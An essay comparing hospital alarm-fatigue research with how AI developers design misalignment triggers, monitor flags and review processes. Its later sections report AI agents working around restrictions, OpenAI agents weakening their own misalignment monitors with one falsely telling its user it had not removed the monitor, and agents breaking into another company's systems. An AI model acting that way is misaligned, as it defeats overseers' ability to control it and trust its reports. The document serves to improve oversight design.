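# Alarm fatigue in hospitals and the design of AI misalignment triggers

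## What hospital alarms and AI misalignment triggers are

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. The term comes mainly from hospitals, where monitors beside seriously ill patients raise so many needless alarms that staff respond late or not at all. Companies that build advanced AI may face a similar problem. Some safety proposals would require them to act when a model shows early signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. If such signs appear every week and almost never point to a real problem, the people who have to act on them could stop taking them seriously. The evidence for alarm fatigue in hospitals comes from measurements, while the risk for AI developers is still mostly inferred.

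Researchers have not settled on one definition of alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of 32 publications, found that most writers describe a process in which frequent or useless alarms lead to overload and strain, which then lead to desensitization and poorer responses. Studies mostly measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires or by observing staff. The response matters most to someone designing an alarm, because a nurse can feel worn out by alarms and still answer every one.

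### How a bedside monitor produces an alarm

A patient monitor receives signals from sensors. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a probe measures oxygen in the blood, and in some patients a thin tube in an artery measures blood pressure continuously. The monitor's computer turns these signals into numbers and compares each number with a low and a high limit. The monitor gives an alarm when a number stays outside its limits for a few seconds, according to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), a study of 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

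Some alarms come from algorithms that search the ECG for dangerous rhythms, rather than from a simple limit. The alarm for asystole, a stopped heart, goes off when the monitor detects no heartbeat for about five or six seconds. Technical alarms report trouble with the equipment, such as a loose electrode. At UCSF, a noisy signal at first produced only a silent text, "Artifact", but if the noise continued, the monitor suspended its search for dangerous rhythms.

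Each patient alarm has a priority level, which determines what the staff hear or see.

| Level | Signal | Example from the UCSF settings |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Three beeps, repeating | Asystole |
| Warning | Two beeps | Heart rate below 50 or above 130 |
| Advisory | One beep | Oxygen saturation below 90% |
| Message | Silent text on the screen | A premature heartbeat |

The most critical alarms also latch, which means that they go on sounding until a clinician silences them.

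Manufacturers choose the factory limits without knowing the patient, and hospitals then choose default limits for whole units. Both have reason to err toward too many alarms. A missed cardiac arrest can kill someone and bring a lawsuit, while an unnecessary beep takes a few seconds of a nurse's time, and the people who chose the limit do not have to hear it. This is an inference from incentives, but the UCSF settings mostly fit it. The hospital lowered the upper limit for heart rate from the factory's 150 beats a minute to 130. It also added sounds to the alarms for atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that many patients live with for years), pauses in the heartbeat and abnormal breathing rates, which the factory had left as silent text. But it downgraded one alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, from a crisis alarm to a single beep.

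These choices, each easy to defend alone, combined with the patients' conditions and the algorithms' errors to produce 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The number of alarms per patient, bed or responder in a given time is called the alarm burden.

### Correct alarms that need no action

A false alarm signals a condition the patient does not have. For example, when a patient brushes her teeth, the movement can disturb the ECG and set off a crisis alarm while her heart beats normally. A valid alarm signals a condition the patient does have, as when a monitor correctly detects atrial fibrillation in a man who has had it for a long time.

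An actionable alarm is a valid one for a condition that calls for someone to intervene or consult, such as when a woman's heart rate drops to 35 and stays there while her blood pressure falls. All other alarms are nonactionable, including all false alarms and many correct ones. For example, an alarm is correct but nonactionable if a man's oxygen saturation dips to 88% as he turns over in bed and is back at 95% before the nurse reaches the door.

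An alarm can be accurate without being useful, so improving accuracy may do little to improve usefulness. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia and found that in 93% of them the episode was too short to warrant treatment. Even a perfectly accurate detector would have sounded for those episodes.

Telling a false alarm from a valid one requires evidence from outside the alarm. To confirm an asystole alarm, the UCSF researchers looked for a simultaneous fall in arterial pressure to near zero, or for a record of a cardiac arrest at that time. They judged the alarm false if a heartbeat was visible in any of the seven available ECG views. Whether an alarm is actionable also depends on the patient, and a nurse often has to walk to the bed to find out, even when the alarm turns out to need no action.

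### The 2010 death and the official response

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical center died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Investigators from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, took this lack of recall as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue "contributed to the patient's death."

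Those alarms were valid and actionable, and the patient was harmed because so many other alarms had needed no response. The case is limited evidence, though. The investigators inferred fatigue because staff did not recall the alarms, but they did not measure how the staff's responses had changed over time. People who do not recall an alarm may never have heard it, or they may have heard it and silenced it out of habit.

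The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert on alarm safety in April 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. The count also includes alarms that staff had switched off or set wrongly, so it doesn't measure deaths from alarm fatigue alone. In 2014 the Commission made alarm safety a National Patient Safety Goal, with further requirements to follow in 2016. The ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, ranked alarm hazards first on its list of health technology hazards for 2014.

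### If-then commitments and precursor behaviors

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated action if a stated thing happens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example in 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

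The "if" in such a promise is a commitment trigger, a condition stated in advance that obliges a developer to take a stated action once it is met. A firing is one instance of an alarm or trigger going off. Anthropic's 2023 triggers concerned what a model could do, but a trigger can also concern what a model actually does. The natural candidates for that kind of trigger are precursor behaviors, such as deceiving a user or gaming a test, which do little harm themselves but may be an early sign of dangerous misalignment.

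The main argument for using mild misconduct as a trigger is that a developer that waits for serious sabotage will act too late. The argument against it is that mild misconduct has many causes, most of them perhaps harmless. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, monitored its own AI agents and found that they could be too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. This could be the beginning of a model that evades human control, but it could equally be clumsy helpfulness, and the behavior alone does not show which.

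No company has adopted the following trigger. It is an invention, but it has the parts that a real one would need.

> If, in any 30-day period, reviewers confirm three or more cases in which a model used inside the company hid an action from its user, within 24 hours the head of infrastructure will withdraw that model's permission to change code and training data. The head of safety may restore the permission only after signing a written account of what caused the behavior and what has changed since.

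Here, the precursor behavior is concealment, automated monitors take the place of the hospital's sensors, and the limit is three confirmed cases in 30 days. There is nothing special about three, but someone has to pick a limit, just as someone at UCSF picked 130.

The number also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the model hides something in one of every 100,000 sessions, and reviewers catch every case. At 100,000 sessions a month, the company should expect one case, and the trigger will seldom fire. At a million sessions a month, it should expect ten, and the trigger will fire nearly every month even though the model is no worse.

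### What three developers' frameworks contain

Anthropic has moved away from fixed conditions. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model crosses that threshold, whether or not it has misbehaved, when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of autonomous action and subterfuge that catastrophic sabotage is plausible.

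Under Anthropic's policy, observed misconduct is evidence in a general judgment of risk. The company promises to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, approved by two senior officers, that describes its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The policy does not set a number of deceptions at which the company must stop. Anthropic firmly promises to delay development only for highly capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or every relevant competitor can make a strong case for its own safety. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

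Anthropic's reasons for giving up prespecified tests in 2024 deserve some weight. It argued that such tests may miss new risks or may be too conservative. In hospital terms, fixed limits produce both missed events and false alarms. It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An earlier version of the policy required a written case about misalignment risks once a model crossed a specific threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. The company wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, rather than rely on that determination alone.

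A framework that relies on judgment has no triggers to fire, so it cannot cause alarm fatigue. But without triggers, employees and outsiders can never point to a condition that was met and show that the company should have acted.

Google DeepMind ties its obligations to capability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, centers on levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. The September 2025 version also approached misalignment through capability levels, which concerned a model's ability to reason about means and ends well enough to undermine human control. The company called these levels exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk. In a post accompanying that version, Google DeepMind (2025) added misalignment protocols for models able to speed up AI research. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's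 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update merged the two areas of risk, and the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capability. It tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that only one of the three areas, cybersecurity, triggers safeguards against misalignment.

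OpenAI's working practice goes further and includes the clearest existing case of a model's behavior requiring a response. The company described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. These look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the report is false.

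An unresolved case therefore counts as a real one, which makes the rule demanding. The rule is also narrow, since a model that only misled a user would probably not trigger it. An expectation that staff will pause is weaker than a public commitment, though OpenAI plans to revise its framework to bring these safeguards together.

OpenAI took two further steps in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behavior, and OpenAI released six reports with it. Misaligned behavior triggers a duty under this framework too, but the duty is to investigate and report, not to pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model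 for good results. This requirement would apply to every run regardless of the model's behavior, so it needs no trigger.

### Flags and commitment triggers

A flag is a single event that an automated monitor or a test marks for review. OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. The monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity.

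A monitor can raise many alerts without finding anything grave. AiNews described OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. When the monitor correctly detected behavior that testers had set out to provoke, the alert was valid but usually needed no further action, much like an alarm for a patient's long-standing atrial fibrillation.

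A commitment trigger binds the organization, and it should fire far less often than monitors raise flags. Under the invented concealment trigger, monitors might raise 2,000 flags in a month. Reviewers might confirm four of them as real concealment, and the trigger would then fire once. Reviewers and on-call engineers handle the flags. The people who respond to a firing have to take a useful model out of service and explain why, and they may see only a few firings a year.

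Fatigue could arise in either group. Tired reviewers would close flags after a glance. Tired executives would grant exceptions, or would decide that the condition had never been meant to cover the current case. No study cited so far has measured either in an AI company, but organizations do reset their own triggers. In 2024 Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint" that prompts more evaluation instead of automatically requiring stronger protections. It did so after concluding that the abilities in question did not call for those protections. That looks more like a hospital correcting a badly chosen limit than like fatigue, but the two can be hard to tell apart from outside because in both cases the alarm ends up requiring less action.

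The levels also depend on each other. The concealment trigger counts confirmed cases, so if reviewers stop confirming them, the trigger won't fire and the executives will see a model that appears to be behaving well. OpenAI's 30-minute rule removes that dependence because a single flag pauses the work if staff cannot clear it in time. But if most of the flags that cause pauses turn out to be harmless, the teams whose work keeps stopping will have a reason to clear the next one quickly.

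## Whether repeated alarms make people respond more slowly

Long before researchers timed nurses on video, psychologists found in laboratory experiments that people responded less often and more slowly to alarms that were usually wrong. Hospital studies also find slow responses where alarms are frequent, but the strength of the link varies between studies. The better controlled of two video studies at the same children's hospital found that recent needless alarms had no effect on response time.

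### Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, these students answered roughly a quarter of all the alarms. The remaining 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

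In the same year, Getty and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to an alarm as its positive predictive value, the share of firings that turn out to be real, varied. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that most responses in this study were quick when the predictive value was 39% or higher, but people were clearly slower when it fell to 25%.

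Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 people in all. In the first, 56 students played control-room operators at a chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of finished product and showed a red light when it classified one as faulty. The students could send the container back for rework or let it pass, and meanwhile they had to do sums on another part of the screen. They gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

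In every group, the detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, so that the share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% across the groups. By the second half of the test, students in the 10% group answered only about 16% of their alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of them. How often people respond to the same detector can therefore depend heavily on how common the real problem is.

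The averages combine students who responded very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one.

Ignoring the alarms was the better strategy under these rules. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and a student cannot tell which. If she ignores them all, she is right 70% of the time. If she answers a random 30%, she correctly answers about 9% of all the alarms and correctly ignores about 49%, so she is right about 58% of the time. Students with unreliable alarms also got more sums done, presumably because they spent less time on the alarms.

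It is hard to call this behavior fatigue, because the test consisted of two blocks of about 13 minutes each, not months of false alarms. The researchers had told the students exactly how reliable the system was, and knowing that most alarms were wrong was enough to make many of them stop answering.

### What happens when people can check an alarm

The second experiment gave 80 new students a button that showed whether the container was really faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do sums. The students ignored almost no alarms. Even in the group whose alarms were false 90% of the time, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. But checking left less time for sums. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students completed about 61 sums on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

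Manzey and colleagues expected the students to stop checking if it took more effort. In the third experiment a check took about 14 seconds, but only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. A heavier workload had more effect. When the fourth experiment added another task, students in the 10% group went back to ignoring most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. In the 30% group, checking was still the most common response.

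So people ignored alarms when they could not check them or when checking competed with too much other work, and a low predictive value was not enough by itself. A nurse outside a patient's room is somewhere between people who can check easily and people who cannot check at all, because she usually has to walk to the room. Her two possible mistakes also differ much more in seriousness than the students' did, since missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than making an unnecessary walk.

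### The first hospital tests

When alarm fatigue became a national safety priority, hospital researchers had barely tested whether repeated alarms make people respond more slowly. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, searched the literature from 1980 to April 2015 and found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. Nine examined response times, and only two of those compared response time with alarm burden.

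In one of the two studies, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond for the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 42.3 seconds for those in the middle, and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and response times did not rise steadily with the number of alarms. The researchers also found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms, which fits poorly with the simplest account of alarm fatigue.

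For the other study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Half of the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general medical ward. The cameras showed the monitor, the patient, and every door and window someone could look through, so the researchers could see whether an alarm was correct and how staff responded. Only 12.9% of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

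The researchers analyzed 647 alarms that might signal a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window, and they counted how many nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit and nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Modeled response time, minutes (95% confidence interval) | Observed median, minutes | Minutes until nurses had answered 75% |
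|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modeled response times rise with each increase in alarm count, doubling overall on the ward and tripling in intensive care. In both units, responses were significantly slower in the two groups with more alarms than in the group with the fewest. The difference between 30–79 alarms and 80 or more could have been due to chance.

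On the ward, nurses' median observed response time after 80 or more needless alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than in the quietest group. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. The slowdown was concentrated in the slowest responses, so a hospital that tracked only its median response time would have missed it.

Bonafide and colleagues called their results "consistent with alarm fatigue" and asked for further research. Their sample was too small to adjust for differences among nurses or patients, such as a nurse's workload or how ill a child was. A nurse may respond slowly to a child who sets off alarms all day because she has examined the child several times and knows the child is stable. The team also started recruitment with the nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew about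 the cameras, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

One long absence could also account for many slow responses. If a nurse spent an hour with another patient while a child's oxygen level hovered around the alarm limit and set off 30 alarms, the study would record many long waits, even though she was away only once and may not have ignored anything. The researchers intended the top category to capture the most extreme 5% of patients, so the 58 ward alarms in it probably came from very few children.

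Paine and colleagues still counted the video study among the four observational studies, out of 24, with a lower risk of bias. Bonafide was also an author of the review, so this rating is not fully independent. The reviewers described the evidence for alarm fatigue as "emerging". Only one of the 24 studies covered more than one hospital, and the studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

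### The larger video study of 2017

Bonafide's team returned to the hospital with a larger sample, which let them consider many influences on response time at once. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, they analyzed 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50, or about one in 235, were actionable.

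Healio reported in *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes but varied widely with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Response time, minutes | Response time otherwise, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
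| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| The child was on the complex care service | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm from the child had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 |

Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, according to a summary of the study in Becker's Hospital Review. If that growth compounds, a nurse five hours into a shift takes about twice as long to respond as at the start.

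The 2017 result weakens the 2015 one considerably. Both studies used the same hospital and two-hour window, but in 2017 the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between nurses and patients. The 2015 association most likely reflected differences between patients or workloads. However, the 2017 study covered only one unit, which was not in intensive care, where the 2015 association had been steepest.

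A two-hour window also cannot measure the effect of years of alarms. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as the others, but these figures don't show whether that is because long exposure dulls the response, because experienced nurses have learned which alarms can wait, or because new nurses are more anxious.

Nurses responded about twice as fast to alarms from a child who had already needed help after an earlier alarm. They may have learned that this child's alarms were worth answering, or such children may have been visibly sicker. Either way, the nurses had not become indifferent to every alarm.

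The most reassuring result is that nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia took this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. That is plausible, but there were only 50 such alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses look better at predicting than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to an intervention or a consultation, or should have done. If the team kept that definition, an alarm answered quickly might count as actionable because the nurse found a problem to treat, while an alarm for a child in the same condition might not count if the nurse arrived ten minutes later, after the problem had passed.

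### Severe alarms in emergency departments

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers many more alarms in less detail, using records of 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, such as one for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one.

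Staff confirmed alarms more slowly when there were more of them, but for severe alarms the effect was tiny. Their median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, which is more than either of the larger departments usually had in an hour. For low-severity alarms, the median rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour.

An extra 128 alarms an hour would add about 27 seconds, or 20%, to the median response time for low-severity alarms, and one second, or 9%, for high-severity alarms. The slowdown for high-severity alarms is much smaller in seconds, but only about half as large in proportion. For a patient whose heart has stopped, the number of seconds matters more.

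Unlike the Philadelphia videos, these figures measure how long staff took to confirm an alarm. Staff confirm an alarm by acknowledging it on the monitor, which they can do without examining the patient. A low-severity alarm stops sounding if the patient's readings return to normal but stays unconfirmed until someone acknowledges it, so a long delay may be harmless. The researchers could not separate true alarms from false ones or measure how many alarms each nurse heard. Staffing also rose and fell with the number of alarms, which could have hidden some of the slowdown.

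In interviews with 20 staff members, some thought that frequent alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". A physician described a different problem, which can occur without alarm fatigue: when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may each assume that the alarm is someone else's job.

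### The reasons nurses give

Response times alone cannot show why a nurse stayed away. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) followed nine nurses at a children's hospital and asked them to think aloud whenever they noticed an alarm. The abstract reports that nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard while outside the patient's room, but there were only 45 such alarms, of which they left 30 unanswered. The other 162 responses the observers recorded took place when the nurse was already with the patient.

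The nurses who stayed away usually had a reason: the alarm had been brief, a colleague was already in the room, they had just examined the child, or a parent was there and would call if something was wrong. The last reason is consistent with the 2017 video study, in which nurses took almost twice as long to respond when family was present. Relying on a parent may be sensible, but it assumes that the parent can recognize danger and knows that the nurse is counting on them.

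Asking nurses to think aloud is a poor way to detect lost attention, because a nurse cannot explain her response to an alarm she did not notice. During the 17 sessions for which *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* has monitor records, the monitors produced 483 alarms, but the observers recorded only 175 responses. Any desensitization would show in the other 308 alarms, which the nurses said nothing about. But some of those were probably out of earshot. Twice, a nurse remarked that she could not hear one patient's monitor from another patient's room.

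In a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, critical alarms also went to devices that the nurses carried, so distance was less of an obstacle. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues monitored ten infants there by video for about 2,400 hours (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms.

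These nurses were also selective. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and they rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The nurses responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room lasted ten seconds or less, so many of the "missed" alarms ended before anyone could have reached the room. In a questionnaire, the nurses did not report receiving more alarms than they could handle in a shift. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether earlier alarms changed later responses, so their study helps explain how nurses choose which alarms to answer but cannot show that repeated alarms make them respond more slowly.

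### Loss of attention, discounting or lack of time

Slow responses to frequent alarms could have at least three causes. People may stop noticing the alarms or feeling that they are urgent. They may reasonably conclude that an alarm is unlikely to matter and give it less weight. Or they may want to respond but be busy with something else. All three fit the definition of alarm fatigue, but they should produce different evidence.

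If attention wears out, responses should get worse as alarms accumulate, even when the share of useful alarms stays the same. Responses to dangerous alarms should get worse too, because a person who has stopped noticing a sound will also miss it when the danger is real. The 2010 death, in which nobody recalled hearing the patient's alarms, seems to fit this explanation. The slowing over the course of a shift might also fit, though a nurse is also more tired after ten hours and knows her patients better.

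If people discount alarms, their responses should depend on the chance that an alarm is real and the harm it might signal. The number of alarms should matter only by changing their estimate of that chance. They should respond quickly to lethal rhythms and unstable patients, change their behavior after an alarm that mattered, and check more if checking becomes easy. The laboratory studies and the larger video study found something close to this. Bonafide's team had a similar view. In a passage quoted by Healio, they theorized that nurses make "intuitive judgments" about whether an alarm represents a threat to life.

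Discounting alarms can be reasonable and still delay the response to one that matters. Ignoring other considerations, a nurse should respond immediately if the chance that an alarm matters, multiplied by the harm her delay would cause, is greater than the harm caused by the interruption. When one alarm in 235 is actionable, the harm from delay has to be more than 235 times the harm from the interruption. A delayed response to a cardiac arrest is easily that harmful, but a delayed adjustment to a child's oxygen supply may not be. The nurse has to guess which she is facing. In the first Philadelphia video study, the text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the message did not help her guess.

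If a shortage of time slows responses, they should slow whenever the workload rises, whether or not the alarms are reliable, and recover when people have less to do. In the larger video study, nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as others. In the laboratory, people almost stopped ignoring alarms when checking them was easy, but ignored them again when given an extra task. A shortage of time can also increase discounting, because a busy person has more reason to skip an alarm that is probably false. But it does not explain why nurses on the same unit reached lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes, since they could evidently find time for alarms they thought mattered.

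*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports a simulation experiment in which each nurse received 30 alarms, only three of them important, once with a wearable device that helped to sort alarms and once without. The device improved the median nurse's response to the important alarms by 118% without reducing the number of alarms. If the number of alarms alone had already exhausted the nurses' attention, better sorting should not have helped so much. However, a short simulation provides little evidence about nurses who have been on the job for years.

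The evidence fits discounting best, with lack of time making it worse. Loss of attention has less support, partly because researchers have seldom used methods that could detect it. The laboratory experiments were too short, the video studies counted only two hours of earlier alarms, and the nurses who thought aloud could describe only the alarms they had noticed.

Newer reviews have not filled that gap. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Much of the evidence is self-reported. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 86.9% said that alarms interfered with their work. These are good reasons to take the problem seriously, but a nurse who reports ignoring alarms may have stopped paying attention, discounted them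 or been too busy. The review also included relevant studies regardless of their quality.

None of this research timed people who review flags from AI monitors, so applying it to them is an inference. The laboratory results are probably the safest to carry over, since they involve general habits of judgment and not the particular sounds and duties of a ward. They also suggest that raising fewer flags may not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags a month, ten of them real, and a developer has it drop half of them at random. Reviewers would have more time for each of the remaining 500 and might pay closer attention. But only about five of those would be real, which is still one in a hundred, so a reviewer who was discounting the flags would have no more reason to trust the next one than before.

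## Finding out why a trigger is being ignored

The right remedy depends on why people ignore a trigger, so a developer or outside inspector has to find the cause before changing the trigger. The hospital research suggests that people may ignore it because their attention is worn out (fatigue in the narrow sense) or because they reasonably discount it. An AI company could also ignore a trigger because responding would cost it money, or because its staff have gradually come to accept behavior that once alarmed them.

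### How far the hospital comparison holds

The hospital entries in this table are based mostly on the studies already described. The entries for commitment triggers are inferences from what such a trigger would require.

| | Bedside alarm | Flag sent to a reviewer | Commitment trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 187 audible alarms per bed per day at UCSF | About seven a day across OpenAI | Perhaps a few a year |
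| Time to respond | Seconds or minutes | 30 minutes for OpenAI's most severe alerts | Hours or days |
| When the truth comes out | Usually at the bedside | Sometimes months later, or never | Sometimes months later, or never |
| Cost of responding | A walk and an interrupted task | Reading a record of the agent's work, or pausing it | Withdrawing a model or delaying a release |
| Who gains from dismissal | The nurse, slightly | The reviewer, and the team whose work continues | The company, perhaps greatly |

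The figure of seven flags a day comes from spreading the roughly 1,000 conversations that reached OpenAI's reviewers over the five months AiNews reported. Hospitals get far more alarms, but reading an agent's work may take much longer than looking at a patient, and we can't calculate each reviewer's load without knowing how many reviewers there are. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and now covers the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluations where they use tools, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The number of flags has probably risen as a result.

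A more serious difference is how long it takes to learn whether a trigger's firing mattered. In early October 2026, two OpenAI agents doing routine coding work weakened the systems that monitor for misalignment, and one of them then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI soon knew what the agents had done, but not why. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

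A nurse who goes to the bed usually finds out whether the alarm needed a response, so over the years she can learn which alarms to trust. A reviewer who wrongly closes a flag may never find out, and the closed flag then counts as one more harmless case, which makes the next flag look less credible. Discounting warnings is therefore harder to justify in an AI company than on a ward, even when reviewers reason the same way nurses do.

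The two settings differ most in who gains from ignoring an alarm. A nurse who ignores one saves a few minutes at most. OpenAI wrote that its response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Studies of nurses' response times don't show how people behave when they have that much to lose by responding.

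### Fatigue and discounting among people who approve an agent's actions

Some of the most useful measurements of people checking an AI agent come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Most of these requests, like most flags, are harmless, and the user has to spot the rare dangerous one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of the prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a figure of 97% for August 2026.

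A high approval rate is not enough to diagnose fatigue. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command known to be dangerous.

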